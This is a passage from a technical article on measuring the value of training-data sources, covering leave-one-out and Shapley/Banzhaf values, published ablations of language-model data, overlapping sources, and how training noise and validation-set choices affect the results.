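| Target task | All classes | Most harmful classes removed | Only related classes kept |
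|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | 81.2% | 83.6% | 75.5% |
| Pet breeds | 83.4% | 87.6% | 87.2% |
| Bird species | 38.4% | 39.2% | 26.7% |
| Car models | 39.6% | 40.6% | 21.7% |
| Dishes of food | 56.2% | 56.9% | 39.4% |

Removing harmful classes raised accuracy on 10 of the 11 tasks, but by more than 1.2 points on only three. These are the best results across different numbers of removed classes, so they slightly overstate the method's benefit. Keeping only the related classes lowered accuracy on seven of the eight tasks tested, all but pets. The model was evidently learning something useful from classes that looked irrelevant. The experiment did not replace the removed images, though, so we can't tell how much of the drop in accuracy came from having less data and how much from the change in the mix of classes.

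### Removing domains from language-model training

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran a leave-one-out experiment on text sources. They grouped the Pile into nine domains and trained nine language models with 1.5 billion parameters, each on all but one domain. They then fine-tuned each model on questions and answers, and compared it on 27 question-answering datasets with a model trained on the whole Pile.

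The table gives the percentage change in score after each removal. The leave-one-out value is the same number with the sign reversed.

| Domain removed | Share of the text | All questions | Biomedical questions | Academic questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | 1.2% | +0.4 | +0.1 | +3.5 |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.9 |
| Books | 6.9% | −2.7 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| OpenWeb (web pages) | 6.9% | −1.4 | −1.0 | +0.6 |
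| Legal | 9.0% | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| Academic | 12.9% | +0.2 | −0.9 | +2.2 |
| PubMed (medical research) | 14.9% | −1.2 | −5.8 | −1.5 |
| Code and mathematics | 19.1% | −0.1 | −1.2 | +1.2 |
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 26.9% | −4.8 | −4.6 | −5.9 |

Size alone does not explain these results, because removing the books hurt performance far more than removing the code, although there was nearly three times as much code. Longpre and colleagues list 88,064 training steps for every model, which suggests that each model trained on the same amount of text, with more text from the remaining domains replacing what was removed.

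A source's topic also doesn't reliably predict which questions it will help answer. As expected, PubMed mattered most for biomedical questions. But removing the academic text improved answers to academic questions, while removing Common Crawl made them much worse. Longpre and colleagues think the web pages and books covered much of the same academic material.

Only social media and academic text had negative values overall, and both values were small. Longpre and colleagues ran each experiment once because of the expense, so gains of 0.4% and 0.2% are weak grounds for removing either source. They advise keeping as many sources as possible.

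They also tested filters that remove apparently poor text from another collection, C4. Removing the 9% of documents that a classifier rated lowest in quality raised the average score by 2.5%. Removing text that a classifier rated as toxic mostly lowered the score, by 1.2% when they removed the most toxic 14% and by 2.7% when they removed 39%. Removing the least toxic 8% raised it by 1.7%. In these data, documents with high toxicity scores often had high quality scores, partly because books contain a lot of strong language.

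The value of a source again depends on the measure. Removing the books or the web pages made the models less likely to produce toxic text, so some of the signs in the table would reverse for a developer who cared mainly about reducing toxicity.

### Source ablations since 2024

An *ablation* is an experiment that retrains a model without one of its parts, and developers now often publish ablations of their data sources. The results depend heavily on whether the remaining data can make up for the missing source.

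*MixtureVitae* (2025) found that the other data in its openly available text mixture could not adequately replace the instruction, reasoning and mathematics data. It compared models trained on 100 billion tokens of the full mixture with models trained on the same amount of the mixture without one component. The model trained on the full mixture solved 47% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The model trained without the web text solved 41%, and the model trained without the instruction data solved 3%.

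Web publishers are much easier to replace. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, 2025) used leave-one-out to measure what a developer loses by respecting websites that have opted out of automated collection. As of January 2025, these sites supplied 8% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of web text. The researchers trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with and without the sites, and averaged the scores on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

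The average was 42.5 with the sites and 42.8 without them. The sites' measured value is therefore negative, but only because of one test, Winogrande, where removing them raised the score from 52.2 to 57.5. On the other nine tests, the average was about 0.3 points lower without the sites. This suggests that the sites have almost no effect on general knowledge. Removing a further 1,158 news publishers also changed almost nothing, which the researchers attribute to republished articles and other sources of the same facts.

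The average doesn't show that models trained without the opted-out sites did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on false statements designed to mislead them. When the researchers continued training such a model, adding the medical sites back improved its medical knowledge.

The developers of *Apertus* (2025), a family of language models, adopted the same restriction. They removed text from sites that block AI crawlers, including text collected before the block. The project's leaders include three of Fan's co-authors. The text was removed for lack of permission rather than to improve performance, and in such cases a leave-one-out value is useful for estimating how much performance the removal loses.

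Books gave a more mixed result in Norwegian. Researchers in a project led by the National Library of Norway trained 17 models with seven billion parameters each, to inform a possible compensation scheme for authors. De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) report in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* that adding books and newspapers tended to improve performance, but fiction seemed to hurt it.

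The models in the comparison trained for the same number of steps, so those without the copyrighted text made about three passes over their data and the others made two. To test fiction, the researchers took a model already trained on the other text and trained it for another 10,000 steps on fiction alone. This differs from removing fiction from a full mixture, so the result doesn't contradict Longpre and colleagues' finding that books are valuable. The 28 test tasks covered skills such as translation, summarising and answering questions, and the novels might have helped more on a test of storytelling.

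Leave-one-out also works later in training. In *SCOPE* (2026), a language model improves by working on tasks generated during training. Its experiments left out one of four kinds of task at a time. The full set did best, and its lead over the strongest reduced set grew from 0.24 to 1.55 points over three rounds. Leaving out writing, planning or summarising tasks lowered the average score by 1.5 to 1.9 points, but each affected different skills. Without writing tasks, the score on one test of answers to users' requests fell by 8.1 points, while leaving out planning tasks mainly hurt the model's research plans.

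None of these four kinds of task had a negative value, and outright harmful sources seem fairly rare in published language-model ablations. That may be partly because developers filter sources before testing them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes testing each new source in small proxy runs. Beam's developers also trace sudden spikes in the training loss to particular batches, inspect the text, and write filters for the bad material so that they can keep the rest of the source.

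## Overlapping and complementary sources

A source's leave-one-out value depends on whether the remaining data can replace it. In the four-source example, A and B were near-copies, and each had a value of 0 although together they raised accuracy by 30 points. Removing only the sources with negative values drops D and does no harm. But if a team also removes the sources with a value of 0, perhaps to save licence fees, only C remains and accuracy is 60%, down from 86% with all the data.

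Overlap can also hide harmful sources. Suppose a fifth provider, E, supplies a near-copy of D with the same wrong labels, and accuracy falls by 4 points whenever at least one of the two is present. With all five sources, accuracy is still 86%. Removing either D or E alone changes nothing because the other does the same damage. Both have a value of 0, so trimming keeps both, and the team never learns that removing the pair would raise accuracy to 90%.

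*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) describes what statisticians call *masking*, in which one outlier hides the effect of another, and notes that Belsley and colleagues discussed it in 1980. *Multiple Influential Point Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces* (2016) warns that any leave-one-out measure may fail when a dataset has several influential points, because of masking and *swamping*, in which unusual points make an ordinary one look suspect.

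Complementary sources cause the opposite error. Suppose provider F has only examples where the right answer is yes, and provider G has only examples where it is no. A model trained on either set alone always gives the same answer and scores 50%, but a model trained on both scores 70%. Removing either source lowers the score by 20 points, so each has a value of 20, and the values sum to 40, twice the actual gain.

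| Pair | Value of each source | Sum of the two values | Loss in accuracy if both go |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, useful near-copies | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| D and E, harmful near-copies | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| F and G, useful only together | 20 | 40 | 20 |

The last two columns differ by the *interaction* between the sources:

$$V(N) - V(N \setminus \{i,j\}) = \text{LOO}_i + \text{LOO}_j - I_{ij},$$

$$I_{ij} = V(N) - V(N \setminus \{i\}) - V(N \setminus \{j\}) + V(N \setminus \{i,j\}).$$

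The interaction is zero when the effects of the two sources simply add up. It is −30 for A and B, 4 for D and E, and 20 for F and G. Measuring it takes one more training run per pair, or 120 for 16 sources. Checking every group of three would take another 560 runs.

Overvaluing F and G does no harm in trimming, because both values are positive. The error matters when someone adds the values up, for example to divide a payment. Two sources can also be harmful only when combined, as when two hospitals record the same disease by different rules. Both may then have negative values, so trimming discards both even though dropping one would have been enough.

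### Clusters and heavy pruning

Shapley and Banzhaf values avoid the zeros, but they have other problems when the analyst discards most of the data. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* demonstrates this with a dataset of eight training points in clusters of three, two, two and one. The model classifies a cluster's test points correctly as long as at least one training point from that cluster remains.

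Suppose each cluster is worth 10 points of accuracy. Seven of the eight training points have a near neighbour, so their leave-one-out values are zero, but dropping all seven would lose 30 of the 40 points of accuracy. The Shapley value divides a cluster's worth equally among its members, while each member's Banzhaf value halves every time the cluster gains a member.

| Cluster size | Leave-one-out value of each point | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
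|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3⅓ | 2½ |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Pruning points from the lowest Shapley or Banzhaf value upwards removes all three points of the largest cluster first, and accuracy falls by 10 percentage points at the third removal. The best order thins out the clusters and can remove four points before accuracy falls. If the test set has the same mix of clusters as the training set, Shapley values don't help either, because all eight points get the same value.

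The problem arises partly because the analyst computed the values only once. Recomputing them after each removal would solve it for any of the three scores, including leave-one-out, because the last point in a cluster would then have a value of 10. With thousands of examples, though, this takes a great deal of retraining.

The same paper found a similar pattern in real data. On CIFAR-10, pruning by Banzhaf value beat random removal until about half the data was gone. Beyond that, values estimated from 10,000 models did much worse than random removal, while values from 1,000 models stayed slightly ahead of it. More precise estimates should not make pruning worse, so the problem is probably what the Banzhaf value measures.

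The paper's own method estimates how much each training example helps with each validation example. It then picks a set of the required size that helps most in total, with a penalty for helping any one validation example more than it needs. This favours sets that cover many different cases. The table shows accuracy on six datasets after keeping 100 of 1,000 training examples.

| Dataset | Random choice | Highest Banzhaf values | The paper's method |
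|---|---|---|---|
| nomao | 81.2% | 71.0% | 83.0% |
| pol | 71.0% | 60.7% | 75.7% |
| adult | 67.3% | 62.8% | 70.3% |
| imdb | 72.9% | 72.1% | 78.7% |
| bbc | 90.1% | 90.5% | 94.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 42.0% | 43.8% | 52.5% |

Choosing data by Banzhaf value was worse than choosing at random on four of the six datasets. The new method had the best accuracy in 24 of 36 combinations of dataset and amount of data kept, and in 28 after tuning. The comparison did not include Shapley or leave-one-out values.

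*When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (Bai and Zhi, 2026) analyses Shapley values for data made of equal-sized groups, where one example is enough to cover a group. Every example then has the same Shapley value and a leave-one-out value of zero, so picking the highest-valued examples amounts to picking at random. Ten random picks from a large dataset with ten groups cover about 6.5 of them on average. In the paper's experiment, the ten examples with the highest Shapley values covered 6.0 of ten groups, compared with 9.7 for a method that kept choosing examples unlike those it already had.

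Which examples are best to keep also depends on how many are kept. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* selected sets for keeping 5%, 10% and 15% of the data, then kept more or less data than planned. Accuracy peaked at the planned size each time and fell steeply on either side. That was an extreme example, and a later analysis found that the larger sets largely contained the smaller ones, but only 0.2% of examples were regularly chosen at all six sizes tested. A leave-one-out value measures the effect of removing one source from the full collection, so it is a poor guide to which tenth of the data to keep.

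### Why the values do not add up

Adding a second copy of the point (3, 6) to the four-point regression shows how one removal changes the effect of the next. The line fitted to the five points predicts 7.53 at x = 4, where the true value is 4. Removing one copy lowers the prediction by 0.53, to 7, and then removing the other lowers it by 3, to 4. The first removal has a smaller effect because the line stays close to (3, 6) while either copy remains.

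Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, prove a formula for this. If a linear regression has c copies of a point, each with leverage h, then removing all of them changes a prediction by

$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times as much as removing one. Here c is 2 and h is 0.41, which gives 6.7, the ratio of 3.53 to 0.53. The ratio is always greater than c, and it has no upper limit as ch approaches 1.

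The formula for the slope of a line through the origin shows why effects interact even when no points are copies. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, write the change in the slope from removing a set S as

$$\hat\beta - \hat\beta_{-S} = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} x_i r_i}{\sum_{i \notin S} x_i^2},$$

where r_i is the point's residual in the full fit. The numerator is a plain sum over the removed points, so their contributions can reinforce or cancel each other. The denominator covers only the points that remain. It shrinks with every removal, so each removed point makes the others' contributions count for more.

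Hu and colleagues studied how to find the set of k examples whose removal changes a prediction the most. Picking the k examples with the largest individual effects can give the wrong set, even in linear regression with exactly computed effects. Similar points can each have a small effect but a large effect when removed together. Removing the two points with the largest individual effects can also change the prediction less than removing only one of them.

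Repeatedly removing the most influential example, refitting the model and rescoring the remaining examples beat the one-pass method for every set size tested. This held in a linear regression on the strength of concrete, a logistic regression on simulated waveforms, and a small neural network on handwritten digits. But if the most influential single example is not in the most influential set, the first removal is a mistake that rescoring can't undo.

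Konrad and Kuschnig found such cases in practice, using a fast, exact method for regressions with one variable of interest. They applied it to seven microcredit trials, each with at least 961 observations. Removing a single observation reversed the sign of the estimated average effect in two trials, and removing 15 was enough to reverse it in all seven. Removing observations in stages usually came close to the largest possible change, though the set removed was often different. In the Mongolia trial, one removal was wrong, and the gap from the largest possible change widened as more observations were removed.

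Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) reached a more reassuring result in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. By construction, the influence estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its individual examples. The researchers trained logistic regressions on five datasets and built 1,700 groups from each, ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the data. They chose many groups of similar examples to make the estimates as inaccurate as possible. The sums still ranked the groups much as retraining did, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99.

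However, the sums were often far from the true effects, and usually too small. But for groups whose removal lowered the test loss, which are the ones an analyst would want to remove, the sum was not a reliable lower bound on the improvement. Koh and colleagues also built artificial cases in which the estimated and true effects had opposite signs.

These findings are compatible with those of Hu and colleagues, because ranking ready-made groups is easier than searching for the most extreme one. Koh and colleagues' groups also differed up to a hundredfold in size, which probably made them easier to rank. The correlations were lower, at 0.77 to 0.86, for a natural grouping in which each group held the examples one crowdworker had written for a language dataset. Adding up individual estimates seems a reasonable way to choose which groups to test by retraining, at least with logistic regression.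 Koh and colleagues left neural networks as an open question.

### The case for leave-one-out

Leave-one-out correctly measures how much performance the model would lose if only this source were removed and all the others were kept. Teams often need exactly this measurement, for example when one provider asks for its data to be deleted or wants a higher fee.

If A's licence is up for renewal and B's has years to run, A's value of 0 is the right figure for the team's decision, because the model will be just as accurate without A. Using A's Shapley value of 15 could lead the team to pay for an improvement it already has. If both licences expire on the same day, the team should apply leave-one-out to A and B as a single source, which gives a value of 30.

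Leave-one-out is often criticized as less informative when data overlap. Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026) reach this conclusion in *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, using a small dataset in which three points have nonzero leave-one-out values. After they duplicate every point, all the leave-one-out values become zero, while most of the nonzero Shapley and Banzhaf values stay nonzero. But the zeros are correct, because once every point has a copy, losing any one of them makes no difference.

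Leave-one-out also does not reward copying. If someone copies C's data and submits it as a new source, the copy has a value of 0. The Shapley value would split C's 10 points evenly, giving the copier 5. In an experiment in *Rethinking Data Value* (2025), the original providers' share under the Shapley value fell to one-half after one group of copies joined, and to one-third after two.

This defence also reduces C's own value to 0. If the values determine payments, neither the copier nor the honest provider is paid. *Rethinking Data Value* avoids this by valuing groups in the order they were produced, which requires knowing that order. The original then keeps its full share and the copies get nothing.

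The stronger objection is that analysts often remove many sources at once. An analyst who discards forty sources wants to know how much worse the model performs without all forty, and the effects of removing each source alone don't determine that.

### Allowing for other sources leaving

Between the two questions lies a common situation in which a team expects some sources to leave but doesn't know which. Tian, Sim and colleagues (2023), in *DeRDaVa*, propose *deletion-robust valuation* for it, with data protection laws in mind that let people demand the deletion of their data. The analyst assigns a probability to each set of sources that might remain. A source's score is its average value over those sets, counting zero whenever the source itself has left. With leave-one-out as the underlying value, the score is

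$$\tau_i = \sum_{M \ni i} P(M)\,\bigl[V(M) - V(M \setminus \{i\})\bigr],$$

where M is a set of remaining sources that includes i, and P(M) is its probability.

In the four-source example, suppose A is certain to stay and B has a 70% chance of staying. A is worth 0 if B stays and 30 if B leaves, so A's score is 0.3 × 30 = 9. B's score is 0 because A is always there to replace it. If each has an independent 70% chance of staying, each scores 0.7 × 0.3 × 30 = 6.3, since it adds 30 only when it stays and the other leaves. The ordinary leave-one-out value is the special case in which every source is certain to stay.

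The method can also reveal masked sources. If D and its near-copy E each have a 70% chance of staying, each scores 0.7 × 0.3 × (−4) = −0.84. Both scores are now negative, so trimming removes both sources.

But the result depends on which sources must leave together. If A and B belong to the same company and can only leave together, neither is ever present without the other, so both scores return to 0. Using the Shapley value as the underlying value avoids this, because it gives A and B 15 points each when both stay and 30 to one that stays alone.

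Tian and colleagues tested the idea by simulating departures and recomputing the ordinary values each time. The average closely matched the scores they had calculated in advance, but the definition more or less guarantees this, so the test mainly confirms that their sampling works. In another experiment with 100 sources, they removed the lowest-scoring sources first and measured the expected accuracy after departures. Expected accuracy rose quickly at first and then declined more slowly than with the other scores they compared.

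The method's weak point is estimating the probability that each provider will stay. Tian and colleagues suggest using surveys or providers' past behaviour, but acknowledge that a provider could exaggerate its chance of staying to get a higher score. An exact calculation for n sources must also consider about 3^n combinations, or 43 million for 16 sources, so in practice analysts would have to sample them.

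### Practical repairs

The simplest fix is to group duplicates into one source before computing values. A and B together then have a value of 30, and D and E together have a value of −4. Both results are correct, and the analyst needs fewer training runs because there are fewer sources. The value of 30 means the team needs at least one of A and B. Another run without B would show that one is enough.

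Exact copies are easy to find, but sources that can replace each other are harder to find because they need not look alike, as may have been the case with the web pages and academic text in Longpre and colleagues' experiment. Bai and Zhi recommend keeping a balanced number of examples from each label when the groups correspond to labels, and otherwise choosing examples that differ in the model's internal representation. The second approach fails when the representation doesn't separate the groups that matter, as they found with Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds. Records of where the data came from also help. Konrad and Kuschnig advise inspecting any influential set directly, especially if it contains duplicates or records from a common source.

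Removing sources in stages keeps the team from losing both A and B. After the team drops A, B's value rises from 0 to 30, so the team keeps it. Staged removal also removes both D and E, as long as the team drops sources valued at zero, not only those with negative values. Once D is gone, E's value falls from 0 to −4, and the team drops it too.

Whatever the method, the analyst should test the removed set as a whole by training once without any of it. With this run, the team that wanted to drop A, B and D would see 60% accuracy instead of 86% and avoid the mistake. *PAD* (2026) ran a similar test on training data for self-driving cars. It sorted synthetic driving examples by value, split them into five equal groups, and retrained the driving model without each group in turn. The model scored 84.31 with all the examples. Removing either of the two lowest-valued groups raised the score, by 0.70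 and 1.41 points, and removing any of the other three lowered it. Each run left out only one group, so dropping both low-valued groups together could gain more or less than 2.11 points.

If the whole-set test goes badly, the analyst can add the removed sources back one at a time, each time keeping the one that helps most. With the five providers, dropping every source valued at zero leaves only C, at 60%. Adding A back gives 90%, and adding B, D or E after that doesn't improve the result. After eight extra training runs, the team has a better model with two providers than it had with five.

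Adding sources back one at a time can still fail for complementary sources that also have copies. Suppose two providers hold copies of F's data and two others hold copies of G's. All four have a value of zero, so the team drops them. Adding any one back then changes nothing, because F's and G's data are useful only together. Grouping the copies first avoids this, because the F block and the G block then have a value of 20 each and the team keeps both.

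## Chance and the choice of validation set

The accuracies in the four-provider example were exact, but measured accuracies contain chance errors. Training a neural network twice on the same data gives two different models, and a validation set is a sample of the cases the model will face. These errors can be larger than a small effect from removing a source.

### Small effects and noise that does not shrink

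The more data there is, the less any one example matters. In a model like the one for the cellar, which predicts the average of its training readings, a reading 10 degrees above the average of the others raises the prediction by 1 degree if there are 10 readings, and by 0.01 degrees if there are 1,000. For other stable learning algorithms, the effect of one example is similarly at most a constant divided by n, the number of examples. Kwon and Zou (2021) note in *Beta Shapley* that the effect shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to 1/n², when the utility is a log-likelihood, which is higher when the model gives the right answer a higher probability.

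As the training set grows, the effect of removing one example shrinks, but the noise does not shrink with it. More training data does not make performance estimates from a 1,000-item validation set more precise, and a neural network's random starting parameters still lead to different models.

Suppose the models trained with and without a source disagree on 2% of 1,000 validation items, and that one of them is right on each of those 20 items. The source's value depends only on how the 20 items split between the two models. If the source has little effect, each item is about equally likely to go either way. For m items and a disagreement rate p, the standard error of the difference in accuracy, which is the typical size of the chance error, is

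$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{p}{m}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.02}{1000}} \approx 0.0045,$$

or 0.45 percentage points. If the source's true value is 0.1 points, the chance error is more than four times the effect. For an effect of size d to equal two standard errors, the validation set needs m = 4p/d² items, which here is 4 × 0.02 / 0.001² = 80,000. Even then, the measured value would exceed two standard errors only about half the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 157,000 items.

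The effect of removing a large source is much easier to measure. If removing a hospital's data changes 10% of the model's answers and lowers accuracy by 2 points, 1,000 validation items are enough for that drop to equal two standard errors.

### Why harmless sources get negative values

Suppose each of 16 sources has a small positive true value of 0.1 points, and removing any one changes 20 of the 1,000 validation answers. By chance, about a third of the sources will get a negative measured value, and another sixth will get exactly zero. An analyst who removes every source with a negative value will discard about five useful ones.

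The most negative values are the most misleading, because a source usually reaches the bottom of the list partly through bad luck. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the 16 values will on average be about 1.8 standard errors too low, or roughly −0.7 points. An analyst who removes that source expects to gain 0.7 points but loses 0.1. With 100 such sources, the lowest value would be about −1 point.

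The exaggeration remains even when some sources really are harmful. Suppose the true values average 0.1 points with a standard deviation of 0.2, so their variance is 0.04. The variance of the noise is 0.45², or about 0.2. The best estimate of a source's true value is then only 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.2), or one-sixth, of the way from the average to the measured value. For a source measured at −0.9, the estimate is 0.1 − 1/6, or about −0.07. Removing the source should help, but by less than a tenth of the apparent gain.

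The errors are not fully independent either, because every value uses the same score for the full collection. If the single run on all the data scored half a point too low by chance, all 16 values are half a point too low, and a source with a true value of 0.4 points looks harmful.

### How much values change between training runs

K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, measured how much leave-one-out results depend on arbitrary training choices. They trained one small neural network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, on 1,000 images, and another to tell the letters A and B apart, on about 800. They computed every training image's effect on the loss for each of 200 test images, then repeated this after changing one feature of training. The table gives the average rank correlation between the two sets of effects.

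| What changed | Digits | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting parameters | 0.037 | 0.004 |
| Order of the training data | 0.046 | 0.005 |
| Batch size | 0.116 | 0.016 |

The rankings were almost unrelated, even though K and Søgaard gave the models with and without an image the same starting parameters. When only those parameters changed between repetitions, the top tenths of two rankings of the letter images had about 12% of their images in common, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

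When the effects were averaged over 20 models and compared with the average from 20 others, the rank correlation rose from 0.05 to 0.13 for the digits but stayed at about zero for the letters. Both tasks were easy, with accuracies of 95% to 100%, so there may have been very little effect to find. A leave-one-out value also averages over a whole validation set, which removes some of the noise in single test images.

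Wang and Jia used accuracy on held-out data as the utility, which is closer to ordinary data valuation. They computed values for CIFAR-10 images five times, changing only the random seed for training. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out values and 0.038 for Shapley values. At every cutoff they tried, up to the top or bottom half of the ranking, fewer than 10% of the selected images were the same in all five runs.

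Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, tested which effects could be distinguished from this noise. They trained small networks on 150 digit images and on 500 CIFAR-10 images, and made 50 versions of each model by taking the last five checkpoints from ten runs. They also removed each training image in turn and made 50 versions without it. For every pair of a training image and a test image, they then calculated a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the training image had no effect. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before treating an effect as real.

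When the starting parameters varied, the average p-value was 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for the photographs. When the starting parameters stayed fixed and only the make-up of the batches varied, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.487. Noise was also worse in more complex models. On the digits with fixed starting parameters, the average p-value rose to 0.786 for a vision transformer, a larger type of image model, in which only a small set of added parameters were trained.

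Some pairs did show a consistent effect in most of the experiments, and Nguyen and colleagues advise trusting values only for those pairs. Identifying them takes repeated training. A steadier estimator does not solve the problem. One gradient-based score that Nguyen and colleagues tested had an average p-value of 0.003 on the digits, compared with 0.331 for the real effects of removal, and they call that stability overconfidence. K and Søgaard likewise found that the steadiest scores were the worst at finding training examples they had deliberately corrupted.

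*Make Every Example Count* (2023) reports a more favourable result for *self-influence*, a score for how much an example affects the model's prediction on that same example. These scores were considerably steadier between two fine-tuning runs of a language model than the influence scores K and Søgaard had tested. Self-influence can help find outliers in the training data, but it does not measure whether removing an example improves performance on other data.

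Diehl and Wilson point out that the comparison behind any data value becomes ill-defined if retraining on the same data gives unstable results. Wang and Jia's solution is to define V(S) as the average score over many training runs on S. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, study the whole spread of results and found that some examples change the spread a lot without necessarily changing the average. For instance, a source could leave average accuracy at 85% but make one run in ten fail badly, and a leave-one-out value based on the average would not show it.

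Because repeated training takes a lot of compute, *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and Souray, 2025) estimates influence from a single run, using a statistical test that allows for training randomness. The method reliably found planted examples that shifted the opinions of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Planted examples probably have larger effects than most examples an analyst would consider trimming.

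### Giving weight to smaller sets

A different response to noise is to use a source's marginal contributions to smaller sets. Let Δ_k be the average contribution of a source to all the sets of k other sources. Any semivalue can then be written as

$$\text{value} = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} w_k\, \Delta_k, \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} w_k = 1,$$

where w_k is the weight on sets of that size. The Banzhaf value, which weights every individual set equally, puts most of its weight on sets of about half the sources, because there are more of those.

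Kwon and Zou's *Beta Shapley* values form a family with two adjustable numbers, α and β:

$$w_k = \binom{n-1}{k} \frac{B(k+\beta,\; n-1-k+\alpha)}{B(\alpha, \beta)},$$

where B is the beta function from calculus. Setting both numbers to 1 gives the Shapley value. Raising α moves weight to small sets. Raising β moves weight to large sets, and the result approaches the leave-one-out value as β grows.

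In the four-provider example, A's average contribution falls from 30 when it is added to no other sources to 20, 10 and 0 when it is added to one, two and three, because larger sets are more likely to include its near-copy B.

| Method | Weight on 0 others | 1 other | 2 others | 3 others | Value of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Banzhaf | 12.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 15 |
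| Shapley | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 15 |
| Beta(4, 1) | 57% | 29% | 11% | 3% | 24 |

Kwon and Zou argue for small sets because a source's average contribution falls as the sets grow, while the noise in it rises. In their analysis, the noise comes from which other examples the analyst happened to collect. They prove that its variance grows with the square of the set size, as long as the sets are much smaller than the square root of the number of examples. In tests on 200 examples with a tenth of the labels flipped, correctly and wrongly labelled examples contributed clearly different amounts to small sets. For sets of more than about 150 examples, the two groups' confidence bands overlapped.

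They then compared the methods on 15 datasets using logistic regression. The table gives the average F1 score for finding flipped labels and the average accuracy of models trained on a quarter of the data, with higher-valued examples more likely to be chosen.

| Method | F1 for finding wrong labels | Accuracy on a quarter of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.178 | 56.4% |
| Shapley | 0.411 | 74.9% |
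| Beta(16, 1) | 0.458 | 75.7% |
| Random choice | – | 72.2% |

Leave-one-out did no better than flagging every example, which would score 0.182 with a tenth of the labels wrong. This fits its near-random results in OpenDataVal. Choosing training data by leave-one-out value was far worse than choosing at random.

But in the test most like trimming, where Kwon and Zou removed the lowest-valued examples first and retrained, the ordinary Shapley value did slightly better than Beta(16, 1) and the others. They attribute this to the Shapley value's greater weight on large sets, which matter more when the analyst starts from the full dataset.

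Wang and Jia argue for the Banzhaf value on the basis of its robustness to noise in the utility scores. They define a *safety margin*, the smallest total disturbance to the scores of all the subsets that could reverse the order of two sources. The definition covers only pairs with a clear difference at every set size. The Banzhaf value has the largest margin of any semivalue. With 16 sources, its margin is 128 times that of the leave-one-out value, and the Shapley value's is about ten times that of the leave-one-out value.

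Most of this advantage comes from averaging over many more models. With 16 sources, the exact Banzhaf value uses 65,536 utility scores, and leave-one-out uses 17. A fairer comparison gives both methods the same number of training runs. With 1,700 runs, leave-one-out can train each of its 17 models 100 times, so each value compares two averages of 100 scores. Wang and Jia's estimator for the Banzhaf value trains on random sets that include each source half the time. It subtracts the average score of the runs without a source from the average of the runs with it, so every run helps to value every source. Each value compares two averages of about 850 scores, which cuts the training noise to about a third of leave-one-out's, although the random choice of the other sources adds variation.

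In the five-seed experiment on CIFAR-10, the Banzhaf values had a rank correlation of about 0.856 between runs. Stability did not always mean better detection of flipped labels. On a fraud dataset, the F1 score for detection was 0.47 for Banzhaf, 0.65 for Shapley and 0.157 for leave-one-out. On CIFAR-10, the scores were 0.22, 0.152 and 0.086.

These methods reduce noise partly by measuring a different quantity from leave-one-out. The Banzhaf value mostly describes what a source adds to a random half of the data, where its effect is larger and easier to detect, rather than what the full collection would lose without it.

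### Errors and gaps in the validation set

Even a large validation set can give a source's value the wrong sign. If the set's labels contain a systematic error, a source that teaches the model the right answer lowers the measured accuracy, and trimming removes that source.

Groups that are missing from the validation set, or make up only a small part of it, cause a similar problem. Suppose that removing a children's hospital's records raises accuracy for adults by 0.8 points and lowers it for children by 10 points, and that children are 5% of the patients the model will serve. With no children in the validation set, the hospital's value is −0.8. With the right proportion of children, it is still negative, at 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 0.8 = −0.26. This value correctly measures the effect on average accuracy, but a team that removes the records because of it lowers accuracy for children by 10 points.

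The analyst can see this by computing a separate value for each group from the same trained models. Because values for separate performance scores add up, Tamine and colleagues can calculate the value under any weighted mix of scores without retraining. Here, the hospital's value is positive when children count for more than about 7.4% of the score.

Chance differences between validation sets also affect the values. Jahagirdar, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Data Valuation in the Absence of a Reliable Validation Set*, drew five validation sets of 200 people each from the same census data and used each to compute Shapley values for 1,000 training examples. Many examples had a positive value with one set and a negative value with another, and this affected correctly labelled and mislabelled examples equally. In another test, a validation set with 105 people from one class and 95 from the other gave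 training examples from the larger class higher values on average.

Overlap between a provider's data and the validation set can distort values even more. Jahagirdar and colleagues split census data among five providers of different sizes. The largest provider had the highest value with an independent validation set, but its value became very low when half of the validation set matched a different provider's data. These experiments used Shapley values, but leave-one-out values are probably at least as sensitive, because each depends on a single small difference.

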